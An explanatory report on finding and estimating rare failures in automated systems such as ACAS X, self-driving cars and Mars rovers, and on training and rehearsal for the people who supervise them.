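The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Many depended on unlucky timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others occurred only when a pilot did something real pilots very rarely do, such as suddenly diving towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely below.

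With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, some of which exposed a real design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level and lets them go around it. In the encounters that exposed the flaw, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew at the same vertical rate as they converged. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it. The search rediscovered it using no information about how the program worked.

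Lee and colleagues used stress tests to show how ACAS X could fail. When they gave plain random sampling the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters, it found no near collisions. Plain sampling is still useful for measuring overall safety, and the FAA used large sets of simulated encounters for this purpose. In one set of 75 million, the rate of near collisions was 3.6 per 10,000 encounters with ACAS X and 4.4 with TCAS, so ACAS X was safer overall. If every encounter counted equally, the relative error of the ACAS X rate would be only about 0.6%.

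The search could vary only the conditions that could be changed in the simulator. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a wrong altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the warning.

### Importance sampling

Knowing the most likely failure helps someone fix the system, but a regulator may also want to know how often the system fails. Importance sampling estimates this with far fewer runs than plain sampling. It simulates dangerous conditions more often than they would occur in operation, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

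Let p(x) be the probability density of condition *x* in real operation and q(x) its density in the tests. As *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) explains, each failure counts with the importance weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated probability of failure is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. If the tests draw some gust a thousand times as often as real weather produces it, a failure in that gust counts as a thousandth of a failure.

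In the gust example, the team could draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, still with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the runs now fail. The weight works out as exp(11.28 − 4.75x), so the failures in the strongest gusts count for very little:

| Gust drawn | Result | Contribution (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Pass | 0 |
| 4.8 | Fail | 9.9 |
| 5.0 | Fail | 3.8 |
| 6.0 | Fail | 0.03 |

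Over many runs, the average contribution approaches the true value of 1.02. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 540 runs, compared with 98 million for plain sampling. At 10 seconds a run, this takes an hour and a half rather than 31 years.

The saving depends on knowing which gusts cause failures. Suppose the controller also fails in downward gusts below −4.75. The true failure rate is then twice as high, but the tests would draw such a gust only about once in 10²¹ runs. The 540 runs would almost certainly miss these failures and give a seemingly precise estimate of half the true rate. The method is still formally unbiased because every gust has some chance of being drawn, but 540 runs are far too few for that to correct the estimate.

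*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a surrogate to find the likely failure region, concentrates the tests there, and then puts a statistical bound on the failure probability. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* summarises these steps as "find, target, certify". The paper's bound has a stated confidence that holds for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual error formulas are only approximations when runs are few.

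No such bound covers a mistake in p(x). If the standard deviation of real gusts is 1.1 instead of the assumed 1, the controller fails 7.9 times in a million instead of 1.02, and the error would be hard to notice in ordinary weather records. More runs, plain or reweighted, would only estimate the wrong failure rate more precisely. The team has to measure more real gusts, particularly strong ones, and even those measurements can't account for events outside the assumed distribution altogether.

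### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

A gust can be described by one number, but traffic involves many vehicles making choices several times a second. In importance sampling, the weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for every choice, and these products can vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to a single manoeuvre, where the variation is manageable.

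*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to longer drives. The background cars behave like recorded human drivers almost all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Because the other choices keep their natural probabilities, most of the weights stay close to 1.

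Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't train a similar network to cause crashes, because crashes were so rare that almost all the training data was uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined up the rest. They discarded 99.3% of the time steps in that experiment, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

For a simulated car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the crash rate in natural traffic was 1.58 in 10 million drives. Estimating that rate to within 30% would take 190 million drives with plain sampling, but took an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic, but the saving in drives was only about a tenth of that increase because the weights were unequal. The weighted method needed nearly 300 crashes for this precision,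 whereas plain sampling needs about 30.

Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million simulated drives in natural traffic, and the weighted rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the estimates. They also tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while testing in natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests.

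These figures measure how quickly the method reaches an answer, which still depends on the model of human drivers. Feng and colleagues varied the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road but left out weather, which they said would first require large-scale data collection.

### Scenarios written by language models

Language models have made it quicker to produce scenarios. The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes ChatScene, which uses GPT-4 to turn a written description of a dangerous situation into a script that the driving simulator CARLA can run. A language model can suggest situations that an engineer might not list, but it can also produce flawed ones, such as a pedestrian inside a building or a crash that no driver could have avoided.

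Newer systems use a language model to propose a scenario and ordinary software to work out the details. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts a formal description of who does what, in what order. A checker rejects drafts that break the rules of the formal language. A compiler then determines which vehicle each clause may move and calculates the paths, and a monitor accepts or rejects the result.

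Independent checking programs classified 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios as valid. The scenarios covered 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the US road safety regulator lists and the public driving data could express. Without that order of calculation, 41% of the scenarios in which a car cuts in became collisions with a tested car that had not yet reacted, which reveal little about its software.

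The valid scenarios caused avoidable failures in learned driving systems, and further training on such scenarios lowered one system's failure rate in critical situations. This is good evidence that the scenarios include useful tests, but it doesn't establish how many separate flaws they exposed, since many crashes can have the same cause.

### From a found failure to a regression test

The automatic check that marks runs as failures during a search can be wrong. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of DriveFuzz, a program that repeatedly changes driving scenarios and runs Autoware in them. DriveFuzz marked 169 of 1,000 runs as failures. Of these, 150 involved running a red light, 76 leaving the lane, 23 a collision and 10 getting stuck, with many runs showing more than one. Reviewers checked the 169 runs manually, found the recorded failure types wrong for 13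 and labelled 19 as uncertain. Most of the failures were therefore real within the simulation, but only a comparison with a real car could show whether they would happen outside it.

The next step is to reproduce the failure, which requires the same software version, scenario, settings and random seeds. The saved seeds were enough for ACAS X, but large driving simulators, such as Li and colleagues', don't always repeat a run exactly. If a failure appears in only 70% of repeats, a fix that does nothing still has a 30% chance of producing one clean run, but less than a 1% chance of producing four in a row.

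To diagnose the fault, engineers change one condition at a time. For the drone with the delay, changing the starting height affects only the size of the swings, but removing the delay makes them die out. This suggests that the delay is the cause. Lowering the gain, for example to 0.47, also fixes the fault in that scenario.

Some failures aren't worth fixing. If ACAS X warned pilots earlier, it could prevent more of the collisions caused by sudden dives, but it would also warn them more often when there was no danger. Giving about half as many alerts was one of its main advantages over TCAS. Its designers had to weigh preventing a very rare collision against giving pilots many needless instructions.

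Once the fault is fixed, the scenario becomes a regression test, which engineers rerun after every later change to check that the fault hasn't returned. One saved scenario is a narrow test, because a fix may work only for that exact case. The drone with a gain of 0.47 settles when the delay is one or two steps, but its swings grow again when the delay is three. Running variations of the original scenario would reveal that limit.

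Cao and colleagues used language models to write such variations. Keeping the original fault in them is difficult. In one case, the tested car had collided with another road user in its path. A language model given only a summary of the scenario and the label "collision" wrote a variation in which the car ran a red light instead. Running a red light is also a failure, but testing that variation wouldn't show whether a fix for the collision had worked.

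Their method has a language model explain the likely cause of a failure from the recorded run. The model then proposes changes to the weather, route or other road users that should leave the cause in place, and fixed rules turn the proposals into scenarios. Six language models and 30 original failures gave 180 variations. After watching the videos and checking the recordings, the reviewers found that 65 clearly kept the original cause, compared with 53 of 180 when the models had only the summary and label. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104), but it was statistically significant (p = 0.011) when Cao and colleagues also counted borderline cases, which raised the totals to 99 and 80.

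Even with the better method, only about a third of the variations were clearly suitable as regression tests for the original fault, and people had to pick them out. An automatic check for any failure would have accepted 94 variations. Feedback helped only a little with the hardest cases. One of the language models received the earlier results for nine original failures that had no clear success, and it wrote 132 more variations over four rounds. Three of these kept the original cause, each for a different failure, and none of the three came from the last two rounds.

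Saved tests can only catch faults that someone has already found, and a change to the software can introduce new ones. Lee and colleagues searched for new faults by running two systems side by side with the same random seeds. Scenarios scored highest when the first system had a near collision and the second did not. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, and the same method can compare a new software version with the previous one.

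Starting from 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 flights, from 10 of those encounters, in which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS didn't. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and ACAS X gave its instructions too late, whereas TCAS warned both pilots earlier. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two systems, they found 39 flights, from 22 of the starting encounters, in which only TCAS failed. All 28 ACAS X failures happened in very unusual situations, but an overall safety score that favoured ACAS X would have hidden them.

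## Training the people who supervise the system

In the stress tests of ACAS X, simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. Real pilots have to notice a warning, decide whether to believe it and then act, and they can make a mistake at any step. The people who supervise drones, spacecraft and missile defences can make the same mistakes. A simulator lets them practise handling failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise in real operation.

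### What a supervisor has to learn

A supervisor has to know what the automation normally does. A drone that suddenly turns for home may be responding correctly to a low battery, and a supervisor who doesn't know this may override it.

Supervisors also need to know when the automation is likely to fail, and they learn little about that from ordinary work. If a system gets one decision in 1,000 wrong and its supervisor reviews 20 a day, a mistake will come up about once every 50 working days. After a few weeks without seeing one, the supervisor can be tempted to stop checking.

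When a supervisor should step in depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an unnecessary intervention does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real failure does 50. The supervisor should then step in whenever the chance of failure is above 1 in 51, or about 2%, so a good supervisor will often interrupt a system that is working properly. Supervisors also need time to understand a situation. A car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres while a remote supervisor spends five seconds working out what is happening, and the wait is longer if many vehicles ask for help at once, as happened when requests from robotaxis overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

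A supervisor can also trust a system too little. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the Pentagon, listed operators' lack of trust among the obstacles to using uncrewed systems and recommended training that explicitly builds trust. But a simulator that shows only successes would build trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one. Supervisors have to see a system's failures as well as its successes to judge how much to trust it.

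### Measuring whether practice carries over

Transfer of training is the effect that practice in one setting has on performance in another. It is positive if simulator practice helps people with the real system and negative if it makes them worse. The usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (Y₀ − Yₓ) / X

*Y₀* is the time that people without simulator practice need in the real system to reach a set standard, and *Yₓ* is the time they need after *X* hours in the simulator. If beginners need 50 hours in an aircraft without the simulator but only 44 after 10 hours in it, the ratio is (50 − 44)/10 = 0.6, which means each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of flying.

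Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured this with student pilots at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the GAT-1, a small Link trainer, alongside their lessons in a light aircraft. An hour cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aircraft, including the instructor. The last column shows how much money the trainer saved per student at these prices.

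| Hours in trainer | Average flight hours to pass | Ratio | Flight hours saved per extra trainer hour | Net saving ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 66 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 38 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 0.68 | 0.17 | −11 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying, but the last four saved only about 40 minutes. An extra trainer hour pays for itself if it saves at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an hour in the air. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that students reached that point between the fourth and fifth hours. A trainer can therefore save a respectable amount of flying per hour overall, even when its last few hours cost more than they save.

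The averages include only the 46 students who passed. The differences between the groups were statistically significant for the time of the final flight check (p = 0.0014), but not for a second measure based on each student's learning curve (p = 0.29). The average savings were nearly the same on both measures. The school calendar limited how much flight check times could vary, which made the first result look more reliable than it was.

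Such a ratio is much harder to calculate for supervisors, because they would have to show their skill on real failures, and nobody will disable an airliner's engine on take-off to test its pilot. Researchers therefore often run quasi-transfer experiments, in which the final test also takes place in a simulator. In *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator*, for example, one group of pilots trained in a full-motion simulator and another in a device with a moving seat. Both groups then took their test in the full-motion simulator, which stood in for the aircraft. A test of this kind can compare two training methods, but it can't reveal a mistake in the simulator used for the test.

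### The Navy's Aegis trainers

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers. It tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides weapons against them, and it can do much of this automatically under the crew's supervision. The Navy trains those crews on land with copies of the ship's combat software running on different hardware.

The largest of these trainers, CIAT, opened in San Diego in December 2018 and in Norfolk, Virginia, in July 2019. It combines the ship's software with emulated equipment and simulated threats, according to NSWC Dahlgren Division's *Navy Warfare Center Engineers Revolutionize AEGIS Combat System Training with CIAT* (2019). CIAT records what happened in the scenario, what each console displayed and what the crew said. Afterwards, instructors can replay a decision and show the crew what they knew when they made it.

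A smaller trainer for air and missile defence opened at Yokosuka, Japan, in April 2022. It has six operator stations and one instructor station, and runs "real tactical code", according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Unveils New AEGIS Virtual Operator Trainer* (2022).

Another trainer, which Defense News saw during its development at Dahlgren, Virginia, teaches sailors to repair the system. Earlier trainers offered about 50 tasks, but this one simulates the equipment down to individual wires, so instructors can choose from some 10,000 faults. When a sailor tried to remove a part without an anti-static wrist strap, the exercise stopped and alerted the instructor. Students can also make software mistakes that would disable a real ship's equipment for days.

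When a simulator on land runs the ship's own software, trainee supervisors see the same odd behaviour that Aegis would show on the ship. With a rewritten model, they might learn to expect something else. The incoming missiles are still simulated, however, and a crew that learns to beat unrealistic missiles may be overconfident at sea.

There is little public evidence of how much these trainers improve performance. A Navy captain called CIAT "better than the systems we have on the ship", and Defense News wrote that improvements in ship handling and combat operations had encouraged the Navy to build the maintenance trainer. Neither the Navy's announcements nor the Defense News report compares crews who used the trainers with crews who didn't, or gives scores from exercises at sea. More practice on the right software very probably helps, but these accounts don't include the data needed to calculate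 a transfer ratio. The Navy could measure the effect by randomly giving some crews more trainer time and scoring all of them in the same live exercise.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

The simplest way to prepare people for failures is to warn them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They recruited 24 engineering students in Berlin and excluded one. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

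All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check the system themselves. In training, the aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two of ten faults for the other. The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

The first time the aid failed to raise an alarm, 80% of the students who had only been warned that it could fail did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had already seen it miss faults. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one missed alarm during the test what the other group had learned in training, but in real operation, failing to notice that first fault could mean losing a spacecraft.

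The training did not help students catch the false diagnosis. About 74% of them carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught the mistake had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who didn't. But about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

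An earlier experiment by the same laboratory showed the reverse effect. Trainees who had received false diagnoses from the aid checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed, so a course for supervisors should include failures of each important function.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that practice alone does not eliminate complacency, that training and instructions can't prevent people from following bad automated advice, and that experts have both problems too. The Berlin results partly agree, since most students accepted the false diagnosis despite a warning. But practice with an aid that fails is very different from hours of practice with one that works. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found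 in *Misuse of automation* that failures had the stronger effect on how people used an aid.

The review also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The Berlin students had two small extra tasks, but a supervisor with a dozen drones would have far more to do. A training simulator that presents failures one at a time, to someone with nothing else to watch, would leave out much of what makes failures hard to notice.

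Frequent failures in training may also teach some trainees to interfere with a system that works well. The aid missed a fifth of the faults in training, while a good aid in real use might miss one in a thousand. Importance sampling also overrepresents dangerous cases, but it corrects for this by weighting each result. People can't make that correction precisely, so instructors should at least tell trainees how rare failures really are.

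### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Supervisors may also fail to recognise an emergency they have practised many times. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied this by putting 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator and presenting them with emergencies such as a stall, an engine failure and a sudden change of wind (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015).

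All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came just as they did in training. When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They knew the procedures but had trouble recognising which one they needed. Geven said that people have to learn to recognise this and that routine drills don't teach it. Casner said that people tend to know exactly what is coming in drills.

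The experiment is good evidence that predictable drills are not enough, but it doesn't show what would work better, because Casner and colleagues did not test another kind of training.

In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft. Ten of them knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and practised each kind of failure in a block. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They faced the failures in mixed order, at different moments and in different winds, and received an explanation of each only after their first attempt at it.

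Both groups then took off from a new airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer hold the aircraft level against the uneven thrust. To land safely, the pilots had to stay fast or use very little power, which neither group had practised.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Of the other eight, four landed elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in the predictable-training group added power when the aircraft began to roll, which made the problem worse.

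The varied training did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, and the two groups did about equally well. The varied training seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, and they could apply that knowledge to a new situation. Varying a simulator's parameters can help a neural network in a similar way.

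The pilots with varied training also took longer to identify some failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two courses by performance in the sessions would probably have chosen the wrong one. The main uncertainty is how long the benefit lasts, because the pilots took the test soon after practising. The groups were also small, although a difference of nine to two would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.002).

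Variety matters partly because no course can cover every possible failure. The Aegis maintenance trainer's 10,000 faults could occur in almost 50 million pairs. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that checklists will become less adequate as aircraft systems grow more complex. They expect surprises to become rarer and less alike as automation improves, which would leave supervisors with less relevant experience when something goes wrong.

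### Supervising a spacecraft that changes its plans

A signal from a spacecraft near Neptune would take about four hours to reach its operators, so they couldn't see what it was doing in real time, as an airline pilot can, and it would have to make many decisions alone. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) tested how people at JPL might supervise such a spacecraft.

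Six people took part over three days, two of them from the research team. They played the roles of scientists, engineers and planners on an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton:

1. The team learned that the spacecraft had spotted a new plume on Triton, which might have vanished by the next flyby.
2. They told the spacecraft to photograph the plume only if its own software found that the plume was still there. This competed with observations they had already planned.
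3. They looked at predictions based on 10,000 simulated outcomes and adjusted their priorities.
4. The spacecraft found the plume and photographed it, but then its camera reset. Of the targets already on the list, it captured only the one with lower priority.
5. The team used the returned data to work out what had happened and why.

The participants generally managed these tasks, but they had to plan in a new way. Operators normally decide which observations to include. Here they ranked the ones they wanted and accepted that nobody could know how far down the list the spacecraft would get. When the team added another observation, one scientist's observation fell from almost certain to 70% likely. The scientist felt that the change had compromised it, although it would still probably happen.

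The timing of information also mattered. The team first assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three observations. The detailed simulation later gave a 2% chance that it could. One scientist said that a real team might have spent a month arguing over a choice it didn't have to make. Castano and colleagues therefore planned to show more of the detailed predictions earlier.

The study tested tools and procedures rather than training. It had no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the participants became better supervisors. The software was a set of mock-up screens that a researcher operated for them. The study is still useful for designing a course because it shows that supervisors have to learn to plan with probabilities and to reconstruct decisions they did not see.

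Makers of drone simulators are beginning to add unexpected events to their exercises. In October 2026, the company SIM Factor and Poland's Air Force Institute of Technology started developing a simulator for drone operators in the emergency services, police and armed forces. The project runs until March 2029. According to Halldale's *Training Drone Operators to Handle the Unexpected*, instructors will choose the terrain and weather, then introduce an unexpected event and watch how the operator responds. To show that these events improve training, the developers would need a comparison like the one at Delft, preferably with a final test on real drones.

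### When a simulator teaches the wrong response

Practice on a simulator can also increase the time trainees need on the real system. *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices* (Taylor, Lintern and colleagues, 1997), a study for the FAA, reports how much flight time students saved by using a trainer that ran on an ordinary computer. They saved between 15% and more than 40% on some exercises, but on others they saved nothing or needed up to 25% more time in the aircraft. Savings were generally largest when students were learning a new task.

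A simulator is dangerous when it makes a wrong response seem to work. The Boeing 737 MAX had automatic software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's electric motor, but then had to move the stabiliser back by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. In the second crash, the Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power but couldn't move the stabiliser with the wheel.

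In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that it had corrected the software in its 737 MAX simulators, which had been unable to reproduce some flight conditions. The New York Times reported that the simulators had not reflected the great force needed to turn the wheel at high speed.

Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of airspeed, so the force on the stabiliser is about 1.85 times as great at 340 knots as at 250, other things being equal. If a simulator used the 250-knot force at every speed, a trainee could cut the power at 340 knots, wind the trim wheel back and recover every time. The trainee would learn that there is no hurry to slow down, but in a real aircraft that delay could make the wheel impossible to turn.

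The flaw probably contributed little to the crashes, because pilots who already flew the previous 737 model could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course, without training in a MAX simulator. It mattered more once the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots. A quasi-transfer experiment would not have found the flaw, because it would have tested pilots on the same light wheel they had practised with.

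Stalls raise a similar problem, because airlines have good reason to practise them in simulators but test pilots rarely stall airliners deeply enough to collect full data. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) cites the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight, in which the crew pulled the nose up during a stall and overrode the automatic system designed to help. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* notes that engineers thought they could build a satisfactory model from analysis, wind-tunnel data and the advice of a pilot who had stalled the aircraft, but that no data existed to confirm this.

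### Realism or variety

Tests of the early Link trainers give only weak support to the assumption, held by many simulator buyers, that a more realistic simulator trains people better. In 1969, 11 hours in an old model saved student pilots about 9 hours of flying, and 11 hours in the newer GAT-1 saved 11. When Povenmire and Roscoe repeated the GAT-1 test for their 1972 report, the trainer saved only about 7 hours. They suspected that the instructors had lost their enthusiasm for the trainer and their patience with its breakdowns. The two GAT-1 results differed more than the 1969 results for the old and new models, although chance could explain the drop from 11 hours to 7.

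Simple equipment can be enough for some skills. Instrument pilots who kept up their skills on a personal computer later showed no statistically significant difference in performance from pilots who had used a more elaborate training device. Adding motion to a simulator can even cause problems. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that pilots can become disoriented when the motion doesn't match the picture.

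The evidence for variety is stronger, at least for unexpected events. Casner's pilots had a high-fidelity simulator but still made mistakes when the emergency looked unfamiliar. The two groups at Delft used the same simulator, so its realism can't explain why one did so much better. The Berlin students learned to notice missing alarms by training on a desktop computer that didn't look or feel like a spacecraft.

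None of these experiments varied realism and surprise together, so they don't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Variety also can't make up for an error in a part of the simulation that determines the right response. For example, a trainee who practised 14 different emergencies with the light trim wheel would still learn the wrong lesson from each.

A simulator for training supervisors has to reproduce the automation's behaviour accurately, which is the best argument for running the deployed software in trainers such as those for Aegis. It also has to reproduce the controls, alarms and delays that affect a decision. Once it does, a training department with money left over will probably gain more from writing new scenarios and hiding them from the trainees than from a better picture or a moving cockpit.

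## Rehearsing a particular operation before it starts

A rehearsal covers a single planned operation and helps a team decide whether to go ahead, whereas a training course prepares supervisors for many situations that may never arise.

### From a plan to a decision

A full rehearsal has five steps:

1. The team loads the current state of the real system, such as its position, battery charge, software settings and any broken parts.
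2. It adds the plan and the best available data on the surroundings, such as terrain maps and a weather forecast.
3. It runs the deployed software on that plan many times, varying the conditions that nobody knows exactly, such as wind or wheel grip.
4. It compares the results with limits chosen beforehand.
5. It approves the plan, changes it and runs it again, or cancels the operation.

For example, a survey drone might have to land with at least 20% of its battery left. In 1,000 simulated runs with different winds, it lands with 31% on average, but with less than 20% in 40 of the runs. Although the average is well above the limit, the plan has a 4% chance of breaking it. The team could shorten the route or wait for calmer weather.

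Smaller risks take more runs to measure. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) simulated a solar-powered rover that has to get back to a safe energy level before its time runs out, and compared four ways of driving back with 100,000 trials from each starting state. With that many trials, a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts should appear about 100 times. In one trial, the slowest rover had three early faults and never reached safety.

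### One day's commands for Perseverance

A radio signal can take about 20 minutes to reach NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. According to *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022), operators usually have at most one chance to send it commands each sol, or Martian day. Because operators cannot correct the rover's course during a drive, they simulate the drive first.

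Their main tool is SSim (Surface Simulation), which runs the rover's flight software on ordinary workstations. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, confirm that operators use it throughout the planning day to predict how the rover will respond to their commands. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe planning in spring 2022, when the rover drove 5 kilometres in 31 sols. A typical day went like this:

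1. Check the rover. An analyst looks for faults in the latest data, checks that all the wheels are on the ground, and looks for hazards in the newest pictures. The analyst then gives a "go" or "no-go" for driving.
2. Load its state. The rover sends back a few hundred kilobytes of compressed data from its memory. A program extracts several hundred thousand variables and converts them for the workstation's processor, so that SSim starts from the rover's own state.
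3. Draw the route. Planners click waypoints on a 3D map. They choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres, then hand over to AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, with a waypoint about every 120 metres. AutoNav judges the ground only by its shape, so planners also draw "keep-out" zones around hazards such as sand traps. Other software turns the drawing into hundreds or even thousands of commands.
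4. Simulate the drive. SSim runs the flight software with these commands on the terrain map. Planners see the predicted track and the messages that the rover would send.
5. Set the limits. Planners use the terrain and the simulated drive to choose how far the real rover may tilt, turn or flex its suspension before it has to stop.
6. Check and send. Separate programs calculate how long the drive will take and check the commands for mistakes. The team then locks the plan and sends it to Mars.

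The fifth step makes the rehearsal useful during the drive too. If the simulated rover never tilts more than 12 degrees, planners might set the limit at 15. A tilt of 16 degrees might do no damage, but it would mean the ground or the rover's position differed from the simulation, so the rover would stop and wait for new instructions.

On sol 379, the first day of the 5-kilometre campaign, the rover had just under three hours to drive. It covered 205 metres before a scheduled radio session ended the drive.

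The team ran SSim about 60 times per planning day at about 20 seconds per run, or about 20 minutes of computing. SSim is deterministic by design, so the same inputs always give the same result. Planners use it mainly to try successive versions of a plan, whereas the third step of a full rehearsal tests one version under many conditions. At SSim's speed, 100,000 varied runs would take 23 days on one computer, but 30 runs of the final plan would take 10 minutes.

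### What the twin rover is for

JPL has a nearly identical copy of Perseverance on Earth, called the Vehicle System Testbed. The team uses it mainly to check, before daily planning, whether a new kind of command is safe to send. They don't drive each day's route with it first, because a three-hour drive would take at least three hours to rehearse and someone would have to build a copy of the Martian ground beforehand.

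One such addition was the Onboard Planner, software that lets the rover reschedule its own day. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, describe the series of test systems that engineers used for it:

| Test system | What it contains | Use |
|---|---|---|
| plansim | A lightweight simulation of the scheduler | Refining test cases quickly |
| Workstation Testset | The flight software with simulated hardware, six times faster than real time | Most of the formal tests |
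| Mission System Testbed | Two rover computers, but no motors | Tests of performance and heating |
| Vehicle System Testbed | The twin rover | Tests of the whole process, from planning to execution |

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the team tested the new planner on the twin in July and November 2022 and ran a final readiness test there in August 2023. Between May and July 2023, the team also tried the planner's basic functions three times on Mars. The rover began using the planner routinely in October 2023.

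Even after tests on Earth, the team limits what a new function can do on its first run on Mars. Verma and colleagues (2022) reported that the rover first calculated its motion from camera images without using the results. AutoNav's first drive was over ground with no obstacles. In a test of another driving mode, engineers lowered the hazard threshold so that the rover would treat small rocks as obstacles. If the software had missed one, the rover could have driven over it safely.

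### Why self-driving produces a range of outcomes

When planners specify the whole path, SSim can predict one track, and the real track will differ mainly because the wheels slip. AutoNav instead chooses the path as it goes. According to *MLNav* (2022), the rover's navigation software considers 1,694 possible paths at each step, looking about 6 metres ahead. A slightly different view of one rock can change the software's choice, which changes where the rover is when it takes the next picture.

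Planners' satellite maps typically have a resolution of 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel, so a rock 30 centimetres wide may not show up. If a planned route contains 20 unseen rocks and the rover can pass each on the left or the right, the rover could take more than a million different paths. Most would end in nearly the same place, but they would differ in length and driving time.

The route a rover drives can differ greatly from the one planned. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* reports that the team planned a 520-metre route through a boulder field, but the rover drove 759 metres. Much of the extra distance came from AutoNav avoiding hazards that the satellite images did not show.

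On sol 385, the rover had more than two hours to drive but stopped after 14 metres. Its route led through a narrow corridor between two craters, with keep-out zones on both sides, and AutoNav found no safe path. The planners had anticipated this and considered it acceptable. Planners rehearsing a self-driving vehicle's drive have to check possible early stops and long detours as well as the most likely route.

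A team can predict such a range by generating many possible landscapes. *MLNav* compared two versions of the navigation software on 1,500 simulated terrains with different slopes and amounts of rock, measuring how often the rover reached its goal and how much longer its path was than a straight line. A team could rehearse a single route in the same way by scattering plausible rocks over the satellite map and counting how often the rover arrives in time.

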